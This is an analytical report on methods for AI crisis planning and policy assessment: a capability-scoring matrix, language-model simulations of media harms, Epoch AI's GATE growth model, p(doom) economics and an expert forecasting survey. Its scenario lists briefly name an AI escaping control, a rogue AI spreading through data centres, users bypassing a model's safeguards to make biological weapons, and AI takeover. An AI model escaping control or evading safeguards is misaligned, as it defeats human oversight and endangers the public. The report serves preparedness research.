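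British officials assess a list of 23 response capabilities against reasonable worst-case scenarios, and in 2026 a dedicated team challenged that assessment for the first time, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan: 2026 Implementation Report*. But a single worst case can mislead planners. Before Covid-19, the official worst case for a pandemic was a form of influenza, and Mengesha and colleagues point out that the preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms. The Cabinet Office is now reviewing its method so that it can consider several scenarios for each risk.

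Earlier planning for AI emergencies relied on a few hand-picked scenarios. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) wrote three for *AI Emergency Preparedness*: an AI system escapes control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model, and users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They looked for gaps in the American government's ability to detect and respond to each. Their ten recommendations included a hotline staffed by AI specialists and inspectors based inside AI companies. Three scenarios are too few to show how widely useful each measure would be.

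### Eight scenarios for each threat

Mengesha and colleagues wanted a more systematic set. They took four classes of threat and chose three two-way axes for each.

| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Few or many have access | Tangible or intangible harm | AI has or has not begun improving itself |
| Concentration of power | Intended or unintended | Authorised or unauthorised use | AI acts alone or a person approves |
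| AI and biology | Intended or unintended | Authorised or unauthorised use | Few or many have access |
| AI and cyberattacks | Intended or unintended | Few or many have access | AI acts alone or a person approves |

Three axes with two values each give eight combinations, and the researchers looked for a published scenario to fit each one. For example, an accident at a government laboratory would fit the biological combination of an unintended outcome, an authorised user and narrow access. When several scenarios fitted, they kept the most severe. Four classes of eight combinations should produce 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so at least three combinations have no scenario.

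For the first British set, experts voted for the combinations they found most diverse and interesting. Covering every combination depends less on personal taste, although someone still has to choose the axes.

### Three gates and two scales

In this scheme a capability pairs an action with a target. "Contain × deployment", for example, means cutting off an AI system that people are already using. The team listed 65 such pairs. For each capability in each scenario, raters first answer three yes-or-no questions, or gates:

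- Applicable (A): does the scenario create a need for this capability? If not, raters leave the rest blank.
- Deployable (D): could a generally competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- Necessary (N): would the response fail without it, because nothing else could realistically take its place?

They then give two scores from 1 to 3. Effectiveness (E) is 1 for a negligible effect, 2 for a partial effect and 3 for a major change in the course of the crisis. Externalities (X) are side effects. A 1 means the only downside is the money and effort required, and a 3 means severe harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original danger. Each scenario also has a severity (S) of 1 for a national crisis, 2 for a global catastrophe or 3 for a threat to humanity's existence.

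Because the ratings depend on when a government acts, raters divide each scenario into stages. They pick the earliest stage at which the response is needed, a well-meaning government would know to act, and the action could still reach its target. They also assume that the earlier capabilities a response would normally rely on, such as detection, are missing, and that the later ones it hands over to are in place. These assumptions make ratings more consistent but can hide the benefit of combining capabilities. For example, containment might work far better with good detection than its rating suggests.

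Once the ratings exist, a government can rank the capabilities by whichever rule it prefers. The paper offers five, two of which are:

- No-regret score = the number of scenarios with A = 1, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2, divided by the total number of scenarios
- Worst-case score = the number of scenarios with N = 1, E ≥ 2 and S = 3, divided by the total number of scenarios

The ratings below are invented.

| Capability | Scenario | S | A | D | N | E | X |
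|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint a lead agency | Rogue AI spreads through data centres | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Appoint a lead agency | AI-run attack on hospitals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Appoint a lead agency | Leaked pathogen design | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Cut off a deployed model | Rogue AI spreads through data centres | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Cut off a deployed model | AI-run attack on hospitals | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
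| Cut off a deployed model | Leaked pathogen design | 2 | 0 | – | – | – | – |

Appointing a lead agency passes the no-regret rule in all three scenarios, so it scores 3 ÷ 3 = 1. Cutting off the model passes only in the first scenario, so it scores 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33. It fails in the hospital attack because emergency services elsewhere depend on the same model, which makes the side effects too severe. It fails in the pathogen scenario because a cut-off comes too late once the design is public. Under the worst-case rule, both capabilities score 0.33 because each is necessary in the one existential scenario.

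A third rule, "decisive only", requires E = 3 and X ≤ 2. It reverses the no-regret ranking: the lead agency scores 0 and the cut-off scores 0.33. None of the rules uses D, which shows whether a government would have to prepare the capability in advance.

Despite its name, the no-regret rule does not measure regret, because it does not compare a capability with the best alternative. It also scores both severe harm and no effect as zero, as with the cut-off in the last two scenarios. That is reasonable if officials would know not to use a capability when it would backfire, but early in a crisis they may not know which scenario they are in.

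### What the pilot found

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and its members did the rating themselves. Mengesha and colleagues therefore present the results mainly as an illustration of what the method could show.

Two forms of coordination, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, came top or near the top under most rules. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which mobilising institutions fell to 0.04 and containing deployment rose to 0.32, the highest score. Those scores would correspond to one and nine of the 28 scenarios. Coordination helps a little in most crises but hardly ever stops one, whereas containing deployment helps less often but can end the crisis.

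If most rules keep producing the same ranking once experts have rated everything, governments could start work before agreeing on how much risk to accept. The pilot is weak evidence for this because it is small and because four of the five rules count many of the same ratings, since they require only that a capability be at least partly effective (E ≥ 2). The ranking changed under the one rule with a higher standard of effectiveness. A government that cares most about stopping a catastrophe would still have to settle that disagreement.

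Loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, while biological scenarios needed few. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of the set may effectively have nothing. If so, half-funded preparations would be nearly worthless. However, this conclusion depends on raters correctly judging that each of the 12 has no substitute, and a yes-or-no gate cannot show whether having 11 is better than having five.

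One scenario, Winning the AGI Race, needed none of the rated capabilities. The researchers suggest that their list may be incomplete, or that an emergency response may not be able to solve the problem.

Governments also looked less ready for some threats than for others. The gap between what scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power, but 38 per cent for biological threats and 36 per cent for cyberattacks. The difference is plausible because many governments already have public health agencies and cybersecurity centres. The ratings assume a generally competent government, so they are weak evidence of how ready any particular country is.

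The team also looked for capabilities that only existential scenarios required, and found just four, all forms of containment. One of these, containing deployment, had passed the decisive-only rule in about nine scenarios, although only seven counted as existential. The mismatch may be because the researchers had not yet rated the severity of their cyber scenarios. Until they do, a government should not assume that containment protects only against extinction.

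Every scenario in the library was compatible with at least two of GO-Science's five futures for 2030, though only 14 per cent fitted Slow Burn, the future with the least capable AI. Officials therefore cannot dismiss these crises as outside the futures their own government considers plausible. But a crisis that can happen in two futures may be impossible in the other three, so the capability to respond to it is not necessarily worth having in all five.

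The most practical recommendations hardly depend on the scores. At little cost, governments could name a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis and check whether they have working contacts with AI companies, suppliers and allies. RAND's players also wanted to know in advance how the government would deal with AI companies, so this advice has some support from outside the team.

### How the choice of scenarios becomes a weighting

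The matrix gives every scenario the same weight, because choosing weights would require the predictions that Mengesha and colleagues want to avoid. They acknowledge that equal weighting is not neutral. How much each kind of crisis counts depends on how many scenarios of that kind the library contains.

Suppose the library has the full 32 scenarios and a capability helps in all eight biological ones but no others. It scores 8 ÷ 32 = 0.25. If the planners split biology into two classes, one for engineered viruses and one for toxins, and wrote eight scenarios for each, the same capability would score 16 ÷ 40 = 0.40. It would rise in the ranking although the danger had not changed. Keeping the more severe of two similar scenarios similarly favours capabilities for extreme crises.

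For example, Mengesha and colleagues count 12 of the 15 scenarios on the American list as terrorism and argue that this skewed the capabilities towards terrorist threats. The Department of Homeland Security chose this balance deliberately, to make up for having less experience of terrorist attacks than of natural disasters. That is a reasonable reason, but anyone who reads only the list of capabilities might think the emphasis on terrorism reflects which disasters are most likely.

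The method's developers describe other limits. It ranks capabilities but does not show how much money each should get. It does not specify triggers, so a government would know what to acquire but not when to start. The exercise models impact with a single-digit effectiveness score, which is an informed guess for any capability that no state has ever used against an AI system.

Expert time is the main obstacle to finishing the matrix. It has 1,820 pairs (65 capabilities across 28 scenarios), and most need several judgements from more than one person. Mengesha and colleagues tried having language models do some of the rating, but say researchers must first check the models' ratings against experts' ratings.

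### A language model as writer and judge

The second study uses a language model to produce both its scenarios and its ratings. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, examined three harms that generative AI might cause through the news media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. They built on *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), in which GPT-4 wrote stories with and without a policy and members of the public rated them. Searching through many policies requires rating thousands of versions, which is too many for people, so the new study used a model instead.

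The researchers started with three short stories for each harm, set in the United States in 2029. In one, a labourer sees a fake news report that drinking pesticide helps people lose weight, and considers trying it. Members of the public had proposed ways to reduce the harms, such as requiring publishers to check facts or schools to teach digital literacy. There were 31 proposals for political manipulation alone, which can be combined in just over two billion (2³¹) ways.

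For each combination it tested, an OpenAI model called o3-mini rewrote the stories as though those proposals had become law. It then rated the old and new versions from 1 to 5 for severity (how bad the harm is) and magnitude (how many people it affects). The researchers scored the combination with this function:

F = αM − βC + γD

- M is the reduction in harm: 0.65 × the fall in severity + 0.35 × the fall in magnitude, averaged over the three stories.
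- C is the total cost of the chosen policies.
- D is the average public rating of those policies, from a survey that asked people how far they agreed with each one and how urgent it was.
- α, β and γ are weights that the user chooses.

If severity fell from 4.0 to 2.5 and magnitude from 3.5 to 2.5 in every story, M would be 0.65 × 1.5 + 0.35 × 1.0 = 1.325. Before combining the components, the researchers rescaled each one so that 1 means one standard deviation above the average for random sets of policies.

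The four researchers rated each policy's cost from 1 (affordable within existing budgets) to 3 (needing substantial new money). If any of them considered a policy legally or technically impossible, it received a 4, and the search excluded it whenever cost had any weight. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.48 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Some of these ratings are hard to defend. A national government campaign about the harms of AI-generated news received a 4, while a very similar campaign about the harms of AI received a 1. A law requiring companies to employ a minimum number of people before using AI also received a 1. The researchers rated the burden on whoever had to act, in this case the government, so the score omits the law's cost to employers.

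The team searched the combinations with a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates natural selection. For political manipulation, the algorithm began with about 200 random sets of policies. It favoured those with high scores, swapped parts between pairs of them, occasionally added or removed a policy at random, and repeated the process until it stopped finding improvements. One run cost between $60 and $180 and took a couple of days. The algorithm finds good sets but may miss the best one, and repeated runs often ended with different policies.

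### Few policies or many

The weights greatly affected the number of policies but had less effect on the apparent reduction in harm. The table shows averages across the three harms.

| Weights on harm, cost and public rating | Policies chosen | Fall in severity | Fall in magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 2 | 1.19 | 0.94 |
| 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 2 | 1.42 | 1.24 |
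| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 3 | 1.67 | 1.49 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 5 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 7 | 1.73 | 1.63 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 11 | 1.76 | 1.60 |

With nearly equal weights, the algorithm usually chose a single policy, partly because of the formula. Each extra policy adds to the total cost, and adding a less popular policy lowers the public rating, which is an average. For political manipulation, the algorithm chose a rule requiring technology companies to be transparent about how they collect and use data.

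When cost had no weight, two-thirds of the runs included at least one policy that a researcher had judged impossible, such as banning the use of AI to misrepresent facts. Barnett and colleagues take this as evidence that experts need to be involved. For real use, they recommend removing impossible policies before the search starts, instead of treating impossibility as a very high cost.

The small differences in harm are harder to explain. One policy reduced severity nearly three-quarters as much as eleven did. The first policy might provide most of the benefit. The language model might also describe less severe harm whenever its instructions mention new laws, whatever those laws are. Testing irrelevant laws, such as a change to parking rules, would help to separate these explanations.

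### Perceived and actual effects

Barnett and colleagues say that their data reflect "perceived harm mitigation, not actual harm mitigation". They checked how well the language model's ratings matched human perceptions. In an existing set of 234 stories, each rated by six or seven people, the raters hardly agreed (0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). The team therefore recruited 109 Americans to rate 18 stories about the three harms, which gave more stable averages. The model's ratings correlated with these averages at 0.79 for severity and 0.71 for magnitude.

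A correlation of 0.79 is fairly high, but with only 18 stories the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.9. The correlation also shows only that the model and the public ranked the stories similarly. If the model exaggerated every difference between stories by half, the correlation would be the same, but the estimated benefit of each policy would be too large. Two of Anthropic's Claude models gave lower ratings than o3-mini overall, but the falls in their ratings did not differ significantly.

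These checks all concern how readers judge a finished story, but the language model determines a policy's effect earlier, when it writes the new version. In the rewritten pesticide story, eight policies are in force, including compulsory fact-checking and cited sources. The false headline still appears, and such stories still tempt John. In a rewritten story about unemployment, publishers have to limit their use of AI and strengthen the human element in journalism. The newspaper becomes warmer and more personal, but Jenna, the journalist who lost her job, does not get it back. Readers might find this version less upsetting, but it contains no evidence about how many journalists the law would keep in work.

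The instructions to the model also contain assumptions about what works. When it rates a story, it has to treat warning labels that people ignore as weak protection. That may be correct, but it means a low score for labelling partly reflects the researchers' view. When it rewrites a story, it must not resolve the harms or comment on whether the laws are effective. This prevents cheerful endings, but it may understate the effect of a policy that would solve the problem.

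Perceived effects can still be useful to a government that wants to know which measures would reassure people or seem pointless to them. Barnett and colleagues intend the method as a cheap way to help policymakers decide which options deserve a proper trial. It would do this well only if perceived effects correlated with actual ones, which the study does not test.

Ross and Ross (2026) gave language models an even larger role in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, where one model played five experts on Germany's energy transition. The simulated panel chose 15 factors with three possible states each and gave 1,890 scores for how each state of one factor would help or hinder each state of the others. A simulated panel of stakeholders then chose a preferred path to 2050.

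Ross and Ross keep the full transcripts, more than 250,000 words, so that anyone can trace a score to the argument behind it. Few human workshops leave such a record. But the five experts all draw on one model's knowledge, so they are likely to share its mistakes, even though they are instructed to disagree. The same is true of the five imaginary judges in the media study, including a venture capitalist and a concerned parent, because o3-mini played all of them.

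*WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to raise questions instead of producing scores. It simulates more than 12,000 people leaving an outdoor graduation ceremony in an emergency. Planners can change an announcement or block an exit, watch the crowd react and ask any simulated person why they ran in a particular direction. Five emergency professionals tried it and found weaknesses in their plans that they had not noticed. They can check these weaknesses at the real site, so the simulation is useful even if its casualty figures are wrong. A similar tool for AI crises might show officials that the public would misread an order to disconnect from the internet.

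*No Note Is an Island* (2026) describes a test of whether language models can predict the actual effects of policies, using five policy changes that affected a crowdsourced fact-checking scheme on the Chinese social network Weibo. Language models and 12 people familiar with the scheme received each policy and up to 90 days of earlier data. They had to predict whether four kinds of activity would rise, fall or stay about the same, both in the first two weeks and one to three months later, which made 40 questions in total. The researchers estimated what would have happened without each policy and compared that with what did happen, counting any difference within 20 per cent as no change.

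The correct answer was "increase" for 16 of the 40 questions, so a useful method has to beat the 40 per cent that a forecaster would score by always giving that answer. Five policies are too few to establish much, and the correct answers depend on the researchers' estimate of what would otherwise have happened. But this test can show that a forecaster was wrong about a policy, whereas a language model's ratings of its own stories can only be wrong about how readers would feel.

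Barnett and colleagues could run a similar test on some of their proposals. If one country required publishers to label AI-generated articles, researchers could record the predicted benefit beforehand and later measure whether readers believed fewer false stories. Mengesha and colleagues have a harder task, because governments have rarely had to contain a rogue AI system. They could start by asking raters who know only the early events of a past cyberattack to score the possible responses, then compare those scores with what worked.

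## GATE, a simulation model of AI's effect on the economy

In March 2025 the research group Epoch AI released GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), an integrated assessment model. Unlike the capability matrix and the rewritten news stories, it uses equations to link AI progress to output or jobs. It appears to be the fullest published attempt to calculate economic outcomes from AI progress. Epoch AI also put a "sandbox" online, where anyone can change the assumptions and see how growth, investment and automation respond.

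### From investment to output and back

The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop in which investment buys computing power and better algorithms, allowing AI to do a larger share of work tasks. Automating those tasks raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more investment.

The model measures AI resources as effective compute, which is the number of calculations available to AI systems, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If a better algorithm gets the same result from half the calculations, effective compute doubles. Money can buy more chips, research into better chips, or research into better algorithms. For algorithms, the research equation is:

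growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

S is the efficiency of algorithms and I is yearly research spending. The constant θ makes the starting pace match the observed one. A positive φ means improvements become harder to find as efficiency rises, and a λ below 1 means extra spending brings diminishing returns. At the default λ of 0.14, doubling the research budget raises the growth rate by only about 10 per cent. The equation for chips has the same form. GATE also makes it very expensive to expand the stock of chips quickly, and slows progress as it nears physical limits.

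Developers use some of the effective compute to train AI systems and the rest to run them. Letting a system work for longer can make up for less training, and by default this is worth up to a 300-fold increase in training compute. Call the adjusted training figure C. The share of tasks that AI can do, f, then depends on C:

f = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log C − log C₀) ÷ (log C₁ − log C₀)

C₁ is the amount at which AI can do every task, 10^36.5 operations by default. C₀ is the amount at which automation starts to spread beyond its initial 10 per cent, about 10^30.6 given the other defaults. Between the two, each tenfold increase in C automates another 15 per cent of tasks. The simulation starts in 2025 with C at about 10^28.2, so C has to grow more than 200-fold before automation starts to spread.

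AI also needs computing power to do the work. The number of "digital workers" on a task is the effective compute assigned to it divided by the amount needed to match one person. By default, that amount ranges from 10^15 operations a year for the easiest tasks to 10^24 for the hardest. The 10^28 operations a year available at the start could support ten trillion digital workers on the easiest tasks, but only 10,000 on the hardest, even if AI could already do them.

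The last two equations turn work into output:

T = (average over all tasks of x^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y = A × T^0.65 × K^0.35

Here x is the combined human and digital labour on a task, and T is the economy's total effective labour. Y is output, K is ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery, and A is a constant. GATE requires ρ to be negative, which makes tasks complements, so an abundance of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another. For example, a hospital with unlimited diagnoses but no extra nurses can treat only a few more patients.

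In GATE, an imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research. The planner chooses the split each year to give a typical household the most benefit from consumption over time, counting later years for less. The model has no companies, governments or workers making their own decisions.

### When half of all tasks cost nothing

The value of ρ determines how much the remaining human tasks hold back the economy. Suppose every task starts with one unit of labour, so that T is 1. AI then performs a share f of the tasks without limit and at no cost, while labour on every other task stays at one unit.

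Because ρ is negative, x^ρ shrinks towards zero as x grows, so the automated tasks drop out of the average. Each remaining task still contributes 1, and together they contribute 1 − f. That gives:

T = (1 − f)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The symbol σ stands for the elasticity of substitution between tasks, a measure of how readily production shifts from one task to another when their relative costs change. With half of all tasks automated:

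- If σ = 0.5, then ρ = −0.5 ÷ 0.5 = −1, and T = 0.5^(−1) = 2.
- If σ = 0.8, then ρ = −0.2 ÷ 0.8 = −0.25, and T = 0.5^(−4) = 16.

If ordinary capital grows in step with T, output can therefore rise by a factor of at most 2 in one case and 16 in the other. If capital stays fixed, the limits are about 1.6 and 6. The table gives these limits for other shares of automation, and also for GATE's default ρ of −0.65, an elasticity of about 0.61.

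| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 (default) | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 1.4 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| 50 per cent | 2 | 2.9 | 16 |
| 90 per cent | 10 | 35 | 10,000 |

Epoch AI took its default from a review that put the elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. Across that range, the limit at half automation runs from 1.8 to about 100. However, the review measured how easily the American economy substitutes capital for labour, and nobody has shown that tasks substitute for one another to the same degree.

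Holding labour fixed on each task matches the GATE option in which people who lose their task to AI never work again. By default, they move immediately to the remaining tasks. With half the tasks automated, this doubles the number of people on each remaining task and every limit in the middle row.

GATE can produce very fast growth even though human tasks limit the level of output, partly because the economy can still approach that limit quickly. If output rose by the default factor of 2.9 over five years, growth would average 24 per cent a year, compared with 5.5 per cent if the same rise took twenty years.

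### Where the default values come from

Epoch AI chose most of the defaults one at a time, from sources of very uneven quality.

| Quantity | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| World output at the start | $110 trillion | World Bank figures |
| Capital's share in production | 0.35 | Published estimates |
| Chips lost each year | 30 per cent | Failures of 18,688 chips in one supercomputer |
| Yearly improvement in chips per dollar | 27.5 per cent | Price and performance records |
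| Yearly improvement in algorithms | 70 per cent | Measured on image and language tasks, then lowered by judgement |
| Tasks automated at the start | 10 per cent | Chosen to fit computing's share of world output |
| Steepness of the cost of adding chips quickly | 4 | Assumed to be well above the usual 2 |
| Greatest possible gain from algorithms | 10,000-fold | Rough arguments that Epoch AI calls highly speculative |
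| Compute for full automation | 10^36.5 operations | Comparisons with the human brain and evolution |
| Range over which automation spreads | 55 per cent of the distance to full automation | "Weak evidence" |

According to Epoch AI's documentation, the values that matter most are the last two in the table and the returns to research on chips and algorithms. These are also among the least certain. For example, the plausible range for full automation runs from 10^33 to 10^41 operations. At the trend the documentation uses, a 100,000-fold increase per decade, crossing that range would take 16 years.

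The paper and the documentation also differ on the returns to research. Progress can accelerate as investment grows if the ratio λ/φ stays above 1, but it slows even with rising investment if the ratio is below 1. For algorithms, the documentation gives a ratio of 1.25. The paper starts from the same estimate but scales λ down after calculating φ, so it derives a λ of 0.14 and a φ of 0.32, a ratio of 0.44.

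The mismatch in the published values could mislead anyone who rebuilds the model from the paper. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher asked an AI coding agent to reproduce the sandbox from the paper and the website. The copy showed much less growth than the original. The researcher blamed the agent's implementation, but the mismatch may have contributed.

### The growth it produces

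Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), reported that while automation is under way in the model, the economy grows at 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 per cent a year. Three months later, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reported that, with the default settings, annual growth can exceed 20 per cent once AI can do 30 per cent of tasks. Growth passes 30 per cent a year, the usual definition of explosive growth, when AI can do somewhere between 50 and 70 per cent of tasks.

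On the default path, the world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They therefore ran the model with three optional features switched on: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors put a 50 per cent chance on automation stopping at 30 per cent of tasks, and displaced workers cannot change tasks. Growth still reaches 12 per cent when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks, which is about the rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies of the 20th century.

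The model's figure for investment is even harder to believe. The planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output, because replacing labour worth about $50 trillion a year justifies a huge upfront investment. Actual spending was a small fraction of that. Adding investors' doubts and the limited rewards from research to the model lowers the planner's spending only to about 15 per cent of world output.

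Potlogea and Ho see the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They also suggest explanations that would count against the model, such as the cost of automating physical work, and admit that they can't identify the main one. When a model's output differs this much from a quantity people can already observe, it is more natural to suspect the model first. The gap doesn't rule out very fast growth, but it is a reason to give little weight to the model's dates and percentages. Epoch AI calls the outputs conditional forecasts and recommends using them only to understand general patterns.

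### Policies in the sandbox

The technical paper says users can subsidise or tax AI research, limit the size of training runs and tax purchases of chips. It reports no results for any of these policies. The documentation lists a control for the gap between the private and social value of research, but none for limiting training runs or taxing chips.

GATE's equations can be used to work out the effect of a treaty that limited training to, say, 10^30 effective operations. Running systems for longer would be equivalent to raising that limit about 300-fold, to 10^32.5, enough for AI to do 39 per cent of tasks. Automation would stop there and growth would eventually slow. A treaty that limited only physical operations would become less effective over time, because GATE's default settings allow algorithms to become up to 10,000 times more efficient.

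GATE cannot show any benefit from such a limit. It measures success by consumption and leaves out accidents, misuse and political unrest. It also has no equivalent of the damage that climate models subtract for warming. In the default version, the planner has already chosen the best available path, so a binding limit or tax can only make the result worse. Restricting AI early, one of the three options in the invented loss table, could therefore never score better in GATE than waiting.

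The research control is the closest thing GATE has to a policy experiment with a published result. Potlogea and Ho found that a tenfold gap between private and social value barely changed investment in 2025. This doesn't show that a subsidy to close the gap would do little at first, because the control also lowers the social return to research, according to the documentation. Comparing runs with and without the control therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a subsidy.

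In one of the two labour settings, workers who lose a task to AI never work again, and in the other, they immediately move to a task that still needs people. The difference in output between the two is a rough upper limit on what retraining could add. The sandbox cannot show how much of that a real retraining scheme would achieve, or how many people would be unemployed in the meantime.

### What the model leaves out

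The technical paper acknowledges the model's omissions. The constant A never rises, so AI does nothing to speed up research in medicine, energy or any other field outside AI, which probably makes growth too slow. Two other simplifications probably make growth too fast: developers never run short of training data, and software can replace a person at any task without needing a robot.

In other cases the direction of the error is unclear. The model has no competing companies, prices, wages or interest rates. It treats all improvements in algorithms alike, whether they make existing abilities cheaper or create new ones. The list of tasks never changes, so people cannot move into new kinds of work. Epoch AI also warns against using the model for the period after full automation, when spending on training falls to zero because no tasks are left to automate.

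The economist Golub, whose review Epoch AI published, recommended the paper for an economics journal and praised its treatment of chips and algorithms. Golub disagreed outright only with the idea that an economy accumulates digital workers, saying that it accumulates algorithms, software and the machines that run them. But Golub considered the constant ρ a significant limitation, to be dealt with in later work, because AI systems that now help experienced professionals might later supervise or replace them, and a fixed number cannot represent that change. Golub also wanted to see the effects of taxes and subsidies, and noted that developers ignore both the harm and the benefits AI might bring to others. If the harm is larger, slowing development could be good for society.

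The AI researcher Greenblatt made the opposite objection, calling some of the assumptions "fatal" because they effectively leave out AI that works faster or better than people. In GATE, research depends on how much money goes into it, so AI speeds up research only by making the world richer, not by replacing a team of scientists with a far better one at the same cost. Greenblatt thought events would most likely move much faster than even the sandbox's 95th-percentile scenario.

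Potlogea and Ho reply that criticism comes from both directions, and that adding more obstacles could amount to forcing the model towards a result someone wants. But errors in opposite directions need not cancel out, and nobody has measured either. Potlogea and Ho accept Greenblatt's central point, because GATE allows rapid software self-improvement only if the whole economy grows at absurd rates, above 1,000 per cent a year. They conclude that people who put the chance of explosive growth this century below 1 per cent or above 99 per cent are overconfident. The model supports this conclusion better than it supports any particular date.

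### Models published since

As of December 2026, Epoch AI does not appear to have released a second version, and it still promises in its documentation to study which inputs matter most. Other researchers have built models that address some of GATE's gaps.

The closest alternative to GATE is the model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. It covers the American economy from 2026 to 2030. AI automates a growing share of office and other cognitive work, and people who lose their jobs have to search for work in other occupations. Unlike GATE, the model can calculate wages and unemployment. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and about a tenth of a point to unemployment.

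Korinek and colleagues take a path of AI capabilities as given, rather than deriving it from investment, and work out its effect on the economy. Users of the online version, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, choose the capabilities themselves. Taking capabilities as given avoids the most doubtful step in GATE, the link from computing power to automation. It also suits scenario planning, because a government can enter the capabilities from each of its own scenarios.

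GATE also assumes somebody always buys what the economy produces. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) drops that assumption and models a contraction that could follow if AI improves quickly, institutions adapt slowly and governments redistribute too little. The contraction's depth and length depend on how fast policy responds, a question GATE cannot address. At the midpoint of the paper's assumed values, costs such as checking AI's work limit AI to replacing about 48 per cent of tasks. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) lets innovation create new tasks, which GATE does not.

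*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI to a standard model of the climate and economy, in which AI both automates work and speeds up innovation. If AI only speeds up innovation, the best rate of investment in AI falls over time as ideas become harder to find. If AI only automates work, the best rate generally rises. With both effects, the rate falls and later rises. GATE leaves out innovation elsewhere in the economy, and this omission could therefore change its results on when to invest as well as its growth figures.

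Economists have not settled the dispute over bottlenecks either. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews models in which slowly improving tasks limit growth, and one in which runaway growth is still possible if automation spreads fast enough. More data would help, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that figures on the computing power used to train new models have been scarce since 2024. Without these figures, modellers will find it hard to improve GATE's most important inputs.

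### Putting a value on catastrophe

Some economic models do include the possibility that AI destroys humanity. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026; first version March 2025) compares a future of great abundance with several in which AI takes over and people die out, either at once or later. The term "p(doom)" means the probability of such an outcome. In the abundant future, machines do all the work and the economy eventually grows about as fast as computing power, which has historically grown by 20 to 30 per cent a year.

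Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a planner acting for humanity should accept in return for that growth, and how much the planner should spend to reduce the risk. In an invented example, a future without such AI is worth 100, abundance is worth 130 and extinction is worth nothing. Abundance is worth only 30 more because each addition to people's wealth improves their lives less than the one before. If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, developing the technology is worth 0.9 × 130 = 117 on average, so the planner goes ahead. If the chance is above about 23 per cent, the average falls below 100 and the planner does better to refrain.

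The answer changes if extra wealth never loses its value. The planner would then accept any risk below 90 per cent if abundance were worth 1,000. Growiec and Prettner consider this case unrealistic. Under the degree of risk aversion they think realistic, the planner pays large sums to reduce even a small risk, and may give up the technology if nobody can eliminate the risk. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, and including these would strengthen the case for spending more.

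This approach can assign some value to a safety policy, which GATE cannot, but the probability of catastrophe has to come from outside the model. In the invented example, eliminating a 1 per cent risk is worth 1.3 and eliminating a 10 per cent risk is worth 13. To value a particular measure, such as compulsory testing, a government would need to decide which probability to use and know how much of the risk the measure would remove.

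## An expert survey of economic impacts under three AI scenarios

Planners who have no trustworthy model of AI's impacts can ask experts for conditional forecasts instead. These estimate what will happen if a stated condition holds, for instance how fast the economy will grow if AI progress is rapid. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collects such forecasts for the American economy in 2030 and 2050.

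### The people and the questions

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete. The final sample contained:

- 69 economists, nearly all of whom study AI, growth or technological change
- 52 AI experts, of whom 27 work at AI companies and 25 study AI policy
- 38 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about world politics
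- 401 members of the American public

The researchers invited 4,866 experts, and only about 3 per cent finished the survey. The economists who did were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited. The researchers gave extra weight to responses from under-represented groups of economists, which changed the results little. Weighting cannot correct for any difference in opinion between economists who accept the invitation and those who ignore it.

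The three scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030.

| Field | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Handles half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Handles almost all that take up to five days | No human freelancer does better |
| Research | Writes literature reviews but rarely solves hard problems | Speeds up invention in automated laboratories | Cuts years of work to months or days |
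| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept | Prize-winning novels |
| Robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly | Do so in any American home as fast as most people | Do this and fix the plumbing in any home in the world |

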